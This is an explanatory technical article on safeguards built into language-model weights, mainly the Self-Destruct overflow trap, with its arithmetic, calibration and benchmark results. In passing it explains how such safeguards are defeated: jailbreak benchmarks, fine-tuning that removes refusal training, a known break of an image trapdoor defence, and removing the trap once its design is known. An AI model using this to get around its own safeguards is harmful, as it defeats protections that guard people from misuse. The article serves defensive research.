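# Safeguards built into language-model weights that disable only targeted behaviour

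## What it means to put a safeguard in the weights

A language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities depend almost entirely on its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers (usually billions) that its developer adjusts during training. An in-weight safeguard is built into those numbers rather than added as a separate filter or second model. It is meant to make the model fail when someone uses or retrains it for a targeted behaviour, such as writing instructions for a weapon, and otherwise leave it working as before. Researchers have tried to do this by making the model's arithmetic overflow, disrupting harmful text as the model generates it, deleting the weights that produce such text, and making the model break down if anyone retrains it for harm.

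A developer has at least three ways to stop a chatbot from telling a user how to build a bomb, the example request in *Safeguarding Language Models via Self-Destruct Trapdoor* (Katz, Alon and colleagues, 2026). The developer can train the model to refuse, so that it writes a sentence declining to help. The developer can also add a filter, a second program that checks the request or the answer and withholds the answer, though the model may already have written usable instructions. Or the developer can build a trap into the weights, so that the calculation breaks down before the model produces an answer. In Self-Destruct, the paper's design, a number inside the model grows past the largest value its number format can hold, and the user receives an error.

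Refusal training is technically an in-weight safeguard, because it changes only the weights. It adds a tendency to decline but leaves the model able to write harmful instructions. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to keep that tendency from taking effect, and it works because the model still has the ability. A trap is inactive in ordinary use, but under a chosen condition, called its trigger, it disables the model's computation so that the model fails. The trigger may be a kind of prompt or a kind of retraining.

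### From text to arithmetic

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector that represents a token at a given layer is the token's hidden state. Each layer adds information from the surrounding text, so "bomb" in a question about explosives and "bomb" in a question about bath products can have quite different hidden states after a few layers. Most of the designs discussed below depend on such differences.

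A layer has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The other is attention, which moves information between tokens, and which the model divides among several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies a token's hidden state $x$ by three weight matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value:

$$q = xW_q, \qquad k = xW_k, \qquad v = xW_v.$$

To settle how much one token draws on another, the head takes the dot product of the first token's query with the second token's key: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is large when both vectors are long and point the same way, and zero when they stand at right angles. The head divides these scores by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the length of its queries and keys, and then applies the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive shares that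 add up to one:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For example, a query of (2, 1) has dot products of 2 and 3 with the keys (1, 0) and (0, 3). Dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives about 1.41 and 2.12, which softmax turns into shares of 0.33 and 0.67. The head adds the two tokens' values in those proportions and passes the result on. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again. An undefined number at any step can spread through everything that follows.

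The weights get their values from training. The developer defines a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and computes its gradient. The gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Training moves all the weights a small step against the gradient,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

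where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, the size of the step. Repeated many times over a large body of text, this produces the model. Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model: as Hadley (2026), in *Guardrails Under Test*, puts it, one adapts the model "by training it further on selected data". Whoever fine-tunes chooses the data. With harmful examples the procedure teaches compliance with harmful requests just as readily as it once taught refusal, and some traps therefore have retraining as their trigger: Yi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CTRAP*, built one, and *Self-Destructive Language Models* describes another, called SEAM.

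One can also compute a gradient with respect to the input while keeping the weights fixed. This gradient shows which small changes to a picture or prompt would push the output in a chosen direction, so attackers commonly use it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A selective safeguard can make two errors. It can miss a harmful request, so the model gives a harmful answer, or it can activate during legitimate use, which is a false trigger. Reducing one error usually increases the other, because harmful and harmless requests overlap. For example, a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask nearly the same question.

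Two measures track the two errors. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that still get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the protected model fails to answer because the safeguard acted. Neither measure means much without the other, since a model that answers nothing has an attack success rate of zero. The attack success rate also depends on which attacks the testers tried and who or what judged the answers. Katz and colleagues, for instance, used another language model as the judge, a version of Llama-2-13B that its makers had fine-tuned for the purpose.

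The benign refusal rate deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful. A safeguard with a benign refusal rate of 1% would then stop about a hundred harmless requests for every harmful one. Filters that run outside the model show that lower rates are attainable. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled. For the successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic and a computing overhead of 3.5%. Its developers measured this over a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the filter running alongside the service. A first stage passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier for a closer check. The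 0.05% includes any queries that deserved refusal, so the rate of false triggers can hardly be higher.

Academic tests of in-weight safeguards are too small to measure false-trigger rates below 1%. Katz and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of their benchmarks, so a single false trigger counts as 1%.

### Who holds what

How much protection a safeguard gives depends on what the adversary can access. Most users of a commercial model can only send prompts through an API, the interface that the provider opens to outside programs, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. According to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this arrangement lets the provider identify its customers, monitor for misuse, enforce its terms, and patch or withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI restored an earlier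 version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Users who can only send prompts cannot switch off a filter, so an in-weight trap is worth adding here only if it provides a second line of defence or saves computation, and the saving is modest if a good filter adds 3.5% to the computation.

Some customers can also fine-tune a model by uploading examples. The provider trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer sends prompts to that copy without seeing its weights. The provider can keep its filters around the copy, but Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) report in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's refusal training. They count closed models with fine-tuning services among those at risk. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*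 page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and no customer will be able to start a new fine-tuning job from January 6, 2027. In a blog post about the change, the software vendor Tessl (2026) reported that managed fine-tuning of Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude was still available through cloud services, though a vendor's blog is weak evidence.

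An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, and Hadley stresses that its developer cannot recall it. One such file, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The developer may publish a filter along with the model, but the filter is a separate program that users don't have to run. Casper and colleagues call such tools "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. The main argument for putting a safeguard in the weights is that anyone who wants the model's abilities has to load the file that contains the safeguard.

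The weakness of a safeguard in the weights is that weights are numbers in a file, and a person who can read them can also change them, by fine-tuning, by deleting some of them, or by overwriting them directly. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they conclude that anyone with enough data and training can undo the safeguards of any model. They think a designer can at most make the job onerous. Katz and colleagues concede that an informed person with access to the weights can find and remove their own trap.

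A claim that a safeguard withstands tampering should state its limits. Qi and colleagues call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it or if removing it that way is significantly harder. They compare testing durability to rating burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes, but it does not cover longer attacks or explosives. Few claims about language models have been this exact, and small changes to the test conditions can greatly affect the result. Qi and colleagues repeated the published test of one safeguard, Representation Noising, which pushes a model's hidden states for harmful text towards random noise. They used the developers' own model, code and data, and changed only the order of the attacker's training examples. At two of the learning rates, the worst of five runs left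 the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected model after the same attack.

### Where the word "trapdoor" comes from

The idea of protecting a model with a deliberate flaw is older than current chatbots. It comes from image recognition, where the standard attack is the adversarial example, a picture changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker usually finds the changes by following the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the late 2010s researchers had proposed many defences, and other researchers had broken most of them.

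Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, which they presented at a computer-security conference in 2020, stopped trying to remove the weaknesses and planted some of their own. Their trapdoor is a faint pattern $\Delta$, in the simplest version a square of six by six pixels in the corner of the image, blended in at a tenth of full strength. During training they taught the classifier two things at once, to label ordinary images correctly and to give any image containing $\Delta$ a chosen label $y_t$:

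$$\min_\theta\; \ell\big(y, F_\theta(x)\big) + \lambda\,\ell\big(y_t, F_\theta(x+\Delta)\big).$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the classifier, $x$ an image, $y$ its true label, $\ell$ the loss and $\lambda$ the weight on the second term. An attacker who wants the label $y_t$ searches for the shortest route to it, and the trapdoor offers a shorter one than any natural weakness. The resulting image need not contain the trapdoor pattern $\Delta$, but it produces activations similar to those of images that do. Shan and colleagues therefore recorded the average activation vector of images containing $\Delta$, which they called the trapdoor's signature. A detector then compared each incoming image's activations with the signature by cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths) and flagged any image that scored above a threshold.

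They tested the scheme on handwritten digits, traffic signs, everyday objects and the faces of 1,283 people, against six known methods of attack. With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial images when they allowed false alarms on 5% of ordinary images. When they allowed only 2%, the minimum fell to about 88%. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped by at most 1.04%.

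These results held for attackers who did not know about the trapdoors. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020), who knew the design, reduced the detection rate of the defence's basic version to 0%. Shan and colleagues responded by adding randomness and extra trapdoors, which cut the success of such attacks from nearly 90% to around 40% in their own preliminary tests. They accepted that the basic version was broken and wrote that defence papers should include tougher attacks tailored to the defence.

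Katz and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration and borrow both its idea and the word "trapdoor", but their design doesn't need aoutside detector. The 2020 trapdoor only marks an attack, and a detector outside the model, which must be hidden from the attacker, catches it. In Self-Destruct, the altered weights halt the model themselves, so the safeguard can be used in a file that strangers will download. However, it is harder to replace once an attacker has learned how it works. Shan and colleagues could reset their trapdoor and detector together, but a developer cannot recall published weights to add a new trapdoor.

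## Self-Destruct: how an overflow trap is built

BF16, the 16-bit number format in which Llama, Qwen and many other open-weight models run by default, can store values up to about 3.39 × 10^38. A larger result overflows, and the hardware stores it as infinity. A language model's ordinary calculations stay far below this limit. Katz and colleagues presented Self-Destruct at a computational-linguistics conference in Rabat in March 2026. It alters a small set of weights so that only harmful prompts push one calculation past the limit. Earlier researchers had damaged models by flipping a few well-chosen bits in their weights, but Katz and colleagues knew of nobody who had used such a weakness as a safeguard.

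The trap consists only of numbers and adds no code to the model file, so it works even with file formats that can hold only weights. The protected model performs the same multiplications as before.

Katz and colleagues build the trap in one attention head of one layer. They run the unprotected model on 500 harmless prompts and 260 harmful ones, and record the hidden state that enters the chosen layer's attention for each prompt. The harmless hidden states form the rows of a matrix $H$, and the harmful ones form the rows of a matrix $H'$. Both matrices have $d$ columns, one for each entry of a hidden state. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model they tested, $d$ is 2,048. The paper does not specify which token's hidden state represents the prompt. The last token is the most likely choice, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from that token's hidden state.

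The procedure does not require the targeted prompts to be harmful. For example, to make a model crash on a secret passcode, Katz and colleagues replaced the harmful prompts with harmless sentences that ended in the passcode.

### Finding directions that harmless prompts do not use

The trap needs directions along which harmful hidden states extend far and harmless ones do not extend at all. If $w$ is a vector of length one, the projection of a hidden state $h$ on $w$ is the dot product $h \cdot w$, which measures how far $h$ extends along $w$. The null space of $H$ contains every direction $w$ on which all the harmless hidden states have a projection of zero, so that $Hw = 0$.

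Katz and colleagues find the null space with a singular value decomposition, or SVD, which rewrites a matrix as a product of three others:

$$H = U \Sigma V^\top.$$

The columns of $V$ are $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. The first is the direction along which the rows of $H$ extend furthest, measured by the sum of their squared projections. Each later column is the direction along which the rows extend furthest among those perpendicular to all the earlier columns. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, which are the square roots of those sums, from largest to smallest. (The method does not use $U$, which records how each prompt combines the directions.) If a singular value is zero, no row of $H$ has any component along the corresponding direction. Katz and colleagues collect the directions whose singular values are zero or close to it into a matrix $V_0$, so that $HV_0 \approx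 0$.

Suppose hidden states had only four entries and two harmless prompts produced (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 3, 0, 0). The third and fourth entries are zero in both vectors, so those two axes span the null space. Two harmful prompts might produce (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 0, 3, 4). The method ignores their first two entries, because harmless prompts also produce nonzero values there, and keeps (3, 4) from each.

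Most of the null space is useless for a trap, since harmful prompts may not extend far along most of it either. The next step therefore looks for the directions within it along which the harmful hidden states extend furthest. It expresses the harmful hidden states in null-space coordinates and applies a second SVD:

$$Z = H'V_0, \qquad Z = U'\Sigma'V'^\top.$$

The first $\delta$ columns of $V'$, written $V'_1$, are the directions with the largest total projection. Multiplying by $V_0$ translates them back into the model's own coordinates:

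$$M = V_0 V'_1.$$

In the four-entry example, the best direction within the null space is (0.6, 0.8), which becomes (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8) in the full space. Both harmful prompts have a projection of 5 on this direction, and both harmless prompts have a projection of 0.

A single direction may not cover every harmful prompt. A request for malware and a request for a racist joke can differ from harmless text in different ways, and an SVD of all the harmful prompts together favours whichever kind is most common or has the longest vectors. Katz and colleagues therefore first sort the harmful hidden states into $n$ groups with k-means, an algorithm that picks $n$ centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. They measure nearness by cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. They then apply the steps above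 to each group separately, always with the same $H$, and the resulting directions become the columns of $M$. Eight groups with one direction each, or about 32 harmful prompts per direction, gave good results in all the models they tested.

### Adding the directions to an attention head

The finished $M$ has eight columns, but the query and key matrices of a head in Llama-3.2-1B have 64. Katz and colleagues fill the width by repeating $M$ eight times, and multiply everything by a large number $D$, which they call the destruction factor:

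$$W' = D\,[\,M \; M \; \cdots \; M\,].$$

They add this matrix to the query weights and the key weights of the chosen head and leave its value weights alone:

$$W_q \leftarrow W_q + W', \qquad W_k \leftarrow W_k + W'.$$

When a hidden state $h$ reaches the head, its query becomes $q + q'$ and its key becomes $k + k'$, where $q' = k' = hW'$. The added term $hW'$ should be close to zero for a harmless prompt and enormous for a harmful one.

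Katz and colleagues aim for an overflow in the product of queries and keys, and try to keep the queries and keys themselves within range. Two vectors of length 1.84 × 10^19 that point the same way have a dot product of 3.39 × 10^38, so the product can reach BF16's limit while both vectors are still far below it. They chose to overflow the product partly because softmax comes next and normalises the scores, so a moderate increase in them should do little damage to harmless prompts. The paper also describes the injected values as exceeding BF16's range, but with the factors it reports, between about 10^17 and 10^18, only the product does.

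### The threshold in Llama-3.2-1B

The figures below, derived from the formulas and published settings, show how far a hidden state must extend along the trap's directions to cause an overflow. Katz and colleagues did not report measurements of these figures.

Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, hidden states of 2,048 entries, and 32 query heads of width 64 in each layer, according to *Keyless Attention* (2026), a paper on a different attention design. Katz and colleagues altered head 3 in layer 10 and set $D$ to 10^18.

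Let $a_1, \dots, a_8$ be the projections of one token's hidden state on the eight directions, and $b_1, \dots, b_8$ those of a token to which it attends. The first token's query then contains the numbers $Da_1, \dots, Da_8$ eight times over, and the second token's key contains $Db_1, \dots, Db_8$ in the same pattern. Next to these, the ordinary parts of the query and key are negligible. The dot product is therefore

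$$q' \cdot k' = 8D^2 \sum_{i=1}^{8} a_i b_i = 8 \times 10^{36} \sum_{i=1}^{8} a_i b_i.$$

It exceeds 3.39 × 10^38 when the sum exceeds about 42.

A token also attends to itself, and in that case $a_i = b_i$ because the same matrix is added to the queries and the keys. The sum then consists of squares and cannot be negative, so a projection of about 6.5 on a single direction is enough (6.5² is about 42), as is a projection of 2.3 on each of the eight. Using the same matrix also makes the sign of a projection irrelevant, which is convenient because an SVD fixes its directions only up to sign.

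Llama models rotate each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. When a token attends to itself, the two rotations cancel out, so the threshold of 42 still holds. When it attends to a token at a different position, the rotations change the query-key product and can make it negative. The trap worked in the models that Katz and colleagues tested, all of which use such rotations.

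| Projection on one direction | Query-key product | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−18 | 8 | comparable to an ordinary score |
| 0.01 | 8 × 10^32 | finite |
| 1 | 8 × 10^36 | finite |
| 6 | 2.9 × 10^38 | finite |
| 7 | above the limit | infinity |

Because the product contains $D^2$, halving the factor quadruples the threshold. With a factor of 5 × 10^17, Llama-3.2-1B would overflow only when the sum exceeded about 170, or when a single projection exceeded 13. A larger factor lowers the threshold for both harmful and harmless prompts. This fits Katz and colleagues' observation that once a factor blocks too many harmless prompts, larger factors block even more.

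The right factor also depends on the model. *Self-Destruct* uses 5 × 10^17 for Qwen2.5-7B, whose attention heads are 128 dimensions wide (*RefineKV*, 2026). Eight directions therefore fit into each head sixteen times, and the sum has to exceed about 85 to cause an overflow.

Attention also divides each score by $\sqrt{d_h}$, which is 8 for a 64-wide head. The threshold of 42 applies if the program multiplies the queries and keys before dividing. If it divides the queries by 8 first, overflow occurs only when the sum exceeds about 339. Katz and colleagues saw no difference between three implementations of attention, so either all three multiply first or the harmful prompts in their tests exceeded the threshold by enough that the order didn't matter.

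Whether 6.5 is a large projection depends on the length of the hidden state. Before attention, Llama rescales each hidden state so that the root mean square of its entries is 1, then multiplies every entry by a factor learned in training. Without those learned factors, the vector would have a length of $\sqrt{2048}$, or about 45. If its direction were random, its squared projection on each of the trap's eight directions would average 1, so together they would contribute about 8 of the 42 needed. Real hidden states are far from random, and the null-space step removes the directions that the calibration prompts use most. Still, the estimate suggests that the sum for an ordinary token would have to grow only about fivefold to cause a crash, a modest margin compared with the enormous numbers involved.

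Every token of a prompt passes through the altered head, as does every token of the answer. One token above the threshold is enough.

### From infinity to a failed answer

An infinite score doesn't stop a program by itself, because computers follow IEEE 754, an arithmetic standard under which calculations continue after an overflow. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) sets out the relevant rules: a result beyond the largest value becomes infinity, and an operation without a meaningful result, such as infinity minus infinity, gives NaN ("not a number").

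The subtraction that produces NaN occurs in softmax. Section 1's formula for softmax uses $e^s$, which overflows in BF16 when a score reaches about 89. As Park and colleagues note, PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries for neural networks, avoid this by first subtracting the largest score, $s_{\max}$, from all of them:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(s)_i = \frac{e^{s_i - s_{\max}}}{\sum_j e^{s_j - s_{\max}}}.$$

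In exact arithmetic, the shares are unchanged. The largest exponent is now zero, so no finite score, even one as large as 10^38, can cause an overflow at this step.

This precaution fails if a score is infinite. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 3, infinity and 5. Subtracting the largest score, infinity, gives minus infinity, NaN and minus infinity. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 0, NaN and 0. Their sum is NaN, and dividing by it makes all three shares NaN. A score of minus infinity would only give that token a share of zero, so it matters that a token's product with itself is always positive.

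The NaN then spreads through the model. The head multiplies the values by the shares, so its output becomes NaN. The layer combines the outputs of all 32 heads with another matrix multiplication, and because every entry of the result depends on every head, the token's whole hidden state becomes NaN. In the next layer, the token's key is also NaN. Any later token that attends to it gets a NaN score, and softmax turns all of the later token's shares into NaN. Within a layer or so, the NaN reaches the last token of the prompt, and from there the scores for the next word.

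What the user sees depends on how the program picks each token. Normally it draws one at random according to the probabilities. Katz and colleagues found that PyTorch then reports an error and stops, because it can't draw from probabilities that are NaN ("not a number"). If the program instead always takes the token with the highest score, it keeps running and returns the same token every time. The order of the model's vocabulary determines which token it returns, and Llama 3 produces a line of exclamation marks. Katz and colleagues used this second method in their experiments so that a successful trigger would not end the test run. TensorFlow usually raises an error as well, though some of its operations pass the NaN along. The trap guarantees only that the model produces no meaningful text, and the surrounding software determines whether anything visibly crashes.

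The model usually fails before it produces the first word of its answer. The name "Self-Destruct" is a little misleading because the stored weights do not change. The model keeps failing as long as the tokens that triggered the failure remain in the conversation, but a new conversation starts normally.

### What the trap does to harmless prompts

Working through the numbers suggests that the trap can spare a harmless prompt from the overflow, but that the altered head probably does not do its old job for any prompt. This too is a derivation from the published formulas. Katz and colleagues argue instead that the trap leaves harmless prompts alone. They reason that the added matrix contributes almost nothing to a harmless hidden state, so the query is $q + q' \approx q + 0$, the same holds for the key, and the head works as before.

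One difficulty is that the calibration set is small. Five hundred vectors span at most 500 dimensions, so in a space of 2,048 dimensions the null space of $H$ has at least 1,548. Harmless text unlike the 500 prompts may regularly use much of that space. In the four-entry example, a third harmless prompt might produce (1, 1, 0.5, 0), which has a projection of 0.3 on the trap's direction. Each further prompt removes at most one dimension from the null space. Katz and colleagues tried sets of up to 1,000 and report that having many more harmless than harmful examples improved the results. The shrinking null space is a simpler explanation for this than the smoothing effect they propose. With 2,048 sufficiently varied prompts, however, no exact null space would remain, and the method would have to settle for directions that harmless prompts use only a little.

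*Gradient Immunity* (2026), which describes a later safeguard that also relies on a null space, distinguishes the examples used to compute the null space from all others. Its formula ensures a product near zero only for the examples used. With Self-Destruct, nearly all the prompts that a deployed model receives are outside the set used to compute the null space.

A small leftover projection does not cause an overflow, but it has a large effect on attention. At a projection of 0.01 on one direction, the query-key product is 8 × 10^32, while ordinary scores have a few digits at most. At this scale, even a slight relative difference between two tokens' scores is a huge gap, so softmax gives the higher-scoring token a weight of one and the other zero. The head therefore attends to whichever token has the best-matching leftovers, regardless of what it learned to attend to. To restore ordinary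 attention, the leftover would have to be around 10^−18.

BF16 is far less precise than that. It stores about eight significant binary digits, so rounding shifts each entry of $W'$ by up to 0.4%. Even for the 500 calibration prompts, whose exact projections are zero, these errors would leave a projection on the order of a thousandth and a product of roughly 10^31.

Rounding also erases the head's original query and key weights. Each column of $M$ has length one and 2,048 entries, so a typical entry is about 0.02, and multiplying by 10^18 gives 2 × 10^16. Numbers of that size in BF16 are more than 10^14 apart. Katz and colleagues note that ordinary weights in Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 have no more than two digits before the decimal point, so adding such a weight to 2 × 10^16 and rounding gives 2 × 10^16 again. Adding $W'$ therefore replaces the old weights with $W'$, and the $q$ in "$q + 0$"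 disappears. FP32, a 32-bit format with more digits and almost the same maximum, would not help, because its numbers at this size are still about two billion apart.

The model keeps working because the damage stays small as long as the scores are finite. The head's value weights are intact and its shares still add up to one, so it passes on an ordinary value vector from the wrong token. The rest of Llama-3.2-1B's 512 query heads continue to work. In Katz and colleagues' tests, the model's average accuracy on question-answering benchmarks did not change, though some other models lost several points. Their procedure for choosing a head compares how often the trap acts on harmful and harmless prompts, but does not separately check whether the model can do without the head. The design therefore depends on most heads being dispensable.

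### Heads that share their keys

The loss may extend beyond one head. The paper's formulas give every head its own query, key and value weights, but in many recent models several query heads share one set of keys and values. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's description of that model family, sharing speeds up the model and reduces the memory it needs while generating text. Llama-3.2-1B has 32 query heads and 8 key heads, so four query heads share each set of keys. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key heads, so seven share each set.

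Katz and colleagues report altering head 6 in Qwen2.5-7B. This must be a query head, because each layer has only four key heads, but the paper does not explain which key weights they changed with it. *Weight Patching* (2026), a study that copies individual heads from one model to another, notes that editing a single head is straightforward in Llama-2-13B, where each query head has its own keys, and that models with shared keys need a procedure that fits their architecture.

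The natural choice is to alter the key head that the chosen query head uses. If Katz and colleagues did this, the other query heads in the group also lose their original keys. Their queries remain ordinary, so their products with the new keys stay near 10^19 or 10^20 even for harmful prompts, far too small to overflow. On harmless prompts, however, their scores are still large enough for leftovers to decide which token they attend to. The trap would then disable four of the 32 query heads in one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, and seven of the 28 in one layer of Qwen2.5-7B.

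A designer could avoid this by giving the chosen query head a private copy of its keys, but that would change the model's architecture, and standard software would need modification to load the file. Deleting the affected heads from an unprotected model and repeating the question-answering tests would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from losing the heads and how much comes from false triggers. Katz and colleagues report no such comparison.

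## Self-Destruct: calibration, protection and cost

The formulas for the overflow trap do not specify which layer and head to alter, how many directions to add, or how large to make the destruction factor. Katz and colleagues chose these by trial on each model. They took their prompts from a collection that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) assembled for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The harmful prompts come from several published sets and are requests for things like a computer virus or a phishing scam. The harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of short everyday instructions, such as to write a Memorial Day speech or make a sentence negative. Katz and colleagues built each trap from all 260 harmful training prompts and 500 of the harmless ones, then compared candidate traps on 100 further prompts of each kind.

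### Choosing the head and the factor

They ranked the candidates by a difference score:

$$\Delta = \text{share of harmful prompts stopped} - \text{share of harmless prompts stopped}.$$

A perfect trap scores 1. A trap that never acts scores 0, and so does one that stops everything. (In the main text Katz and colleagues print the subtraction the other way round, which would give a good trap a negative score. Their appendix has it in this order.)

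The layer, the head and the number of directions were chosen by trying combinations one after another. In Llama-3.2-1B, layer 10 worked best, and layers 9 and 11 did about as well. Many heads within a layer gave similar scores, so the choice of layer mattered more than the choice of head.

The destruction factor needs far fewer trials. Because a larger factor lowers the overflow threshold, refusal rates for both harmful and harmless prompts can only rise with the factor. A factor that stops too many harmless prompts therefore rules out all larger factors, and one that misses too many harmful prompts rules out all smaller ones. This allows a binary search, which tests a factor in the middle of the range, discards the half that cannot contain the answer, and repeats. Katz and colleagues searched between about 1.4 × 10^17 and 1.8 × 10^19, a 128-fold range. If each trial halves the range on a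 logarithmic scale, seven trials narrow the factor to within about 4%. If a factor fails in both ways at once, no factor will work for that head, and the search can move on.

All ten chosen factors lie near the bottom of the search range, between 1.47 × 10^17 and 10^18. The lowest, for Mistral-7B, is almost at the lower limit, so the best factor for that model may have been smaller than any the search allowed.

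### Why 0.97 to 0.99 is not a held-out result

Katz and colleagues report that every model scored above 0.97, both on the prompts that built the trap and on the 200 comparison prompts. On the comparison prompts, most of the models with 7 billion or more parameters reached 0.99. The comparison scores are not held-out results, though Katz and colleagues call them test scores, because they used the same 200 prompts to choose the layer, the head and the factor.

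The highest score among many candidates usually overstates that candidate's true performance, because the score is partly luck. Suppose fifty candidate traps each truly stopped 98% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, a difference of 0.96. On 200 prompts, each would have about a 9% chance of making at most one mistake and so scoring 0.99 or better. If their mistakes were independent, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one of the fifty scored that high. Real candidates share the same prompts and often the same layer, so their mistakes overlap and the inflation is smaller. Katz and colleagues do not report enough to work out how much smaller.

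A difference above 0.97 also means that the trap stopped fewer than 3% of the harmless comparison prompts. The same traps stopped a much larger share of other harmless questions.

### Ten models on eight benchmarks

Katz and colleagues tested ten models from five families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks they had kept out of the calibration. They drew 100 prompts at random from each benchmark.

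Four of the benchmarks measure protection. MalwareGen contains requests for malicious code, and PromptInject contains prompts telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. AutoDAN contains jailbreaks generated by a program, and PAIR contains jailbreaks that one language model wrote against another. Nobody optimised these prompts against the protected models or their unprotected versions, so the results apply to attackers who reuse known jailbreaks.

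The other four benchmarks measure how much protection reduces performance on ordinary questions: PIQA (everyday physical knowledge), SIQA (social situations), OpenBookQA (elementary science) and ARC (harder science). The table gives the average for each group of four, calculated from Katz and colleagues' results for the individual benchmarks. Each cell shows the percentage for the unprotected model, then for the protected one.

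| Model | Attack success | Benign refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-3B | 13.3 → 5.8 | 0 → 3.5 | 57.8 → 56.5 |
| Falcon3-7B | 10.8 → 6.5 | 0 → 0 | 61.3 → 79.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 → 11.8 | 0 → 0.5 | 27.0 → 27.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.8 → 6.3 | 2.0 → 20.8 | 7.3 → 11.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 44.8 → 8.3 | 0.5 → 3.8 | 70.0 → 66.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.8 → 2.0 | 0 → 7.5 | 73.5 → 69.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.3 → 4.3 | 0 → 12.8 | 80.8 → 75.3 |
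| Qwen2.5-14B | 14.5 → 4.5 | 2.3 → 3.5 | 83.0 → 83.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.5 → 4.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 44.8 → 45.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.3 → 2.0 | 0 → 6.0 | 81.0 → 77.0 |

Across all ten models, the average attack success rate falls from about 20% to just under 6%, while average refusals of benign requests rise from about half a per cent to 6%. The unprotected models have no trap to trigger, so their refusals are probably cases of the model declining to answer. The increase is therefore a better measure of false triggers than the protected models' refusal rate alone.

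The design works best on Qwen2.5-14B, where average attack success falls by more than two-thirds, benign refusals barely change and accuracy stays at 83%. However, 12 of the 100 PAIR jailbreaks still work, down from 25.

Qwen2.5-7B has the same design and destruction factor but loses much more ordinary performance. Attack success drops from 36% to 2% on MalwareGen and from 11% to zero on AutoDAN, but the protected model also breaks down on 19% of PIQA questions and 22% of SIQA questions, and its average accuracy falls by 5.5 points. The trade-off is more extreme for Llama-3.2-3B. It was the easiest model to persuade to write malware, and the trap cuts that rate from 75% to 12%. However, the protected model also breaks down on 22% of ARC questions and 36% of PIQA questions, which are about household objects, and few people would use a model that fails on them that often.

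Llama-3.2-1B has the opposite problem. Its trap almost never acts on ordinary questions, but it also gives little protection. Attack success on MalwareGen falls only by about half, from 31% to 16%, and on PromptInject it rises from 13% to 18%.

Each model received only one trap, so these differences could come from the models or from which head the search happened to pick. Building several traps per model from different samples of prompts would distinguish these explanations.

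### Where the lost accuracy comes from

The altered head no longer does its old job, so a protected model could lose accuracy from that damage as well as from false triggers. The published figures allow a rough estimate of each effect. On SIQA, Gemma-2-9B answers 73% of questions correctly without the trap, and with the trap it fails on 17 of the 100 questions. If those 17 were typical, the failures would remove about 12 correct answers, which matches the actual drop of 12 points.

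The same estimate works tolerably for Falcon3-3B, Mistral-7B, the three Qwen models and Gemma-2-9B. (The accuracy figures for the other four models have separate problems.) Across these six, the estimate predicts an average loss of about 4 points from false triggers, and the actual loss is about 3. Losing the head therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on multiple-choice questions. The actual loss may be smaller than predicted partly because the overflow sometimes comes after the model has answered.

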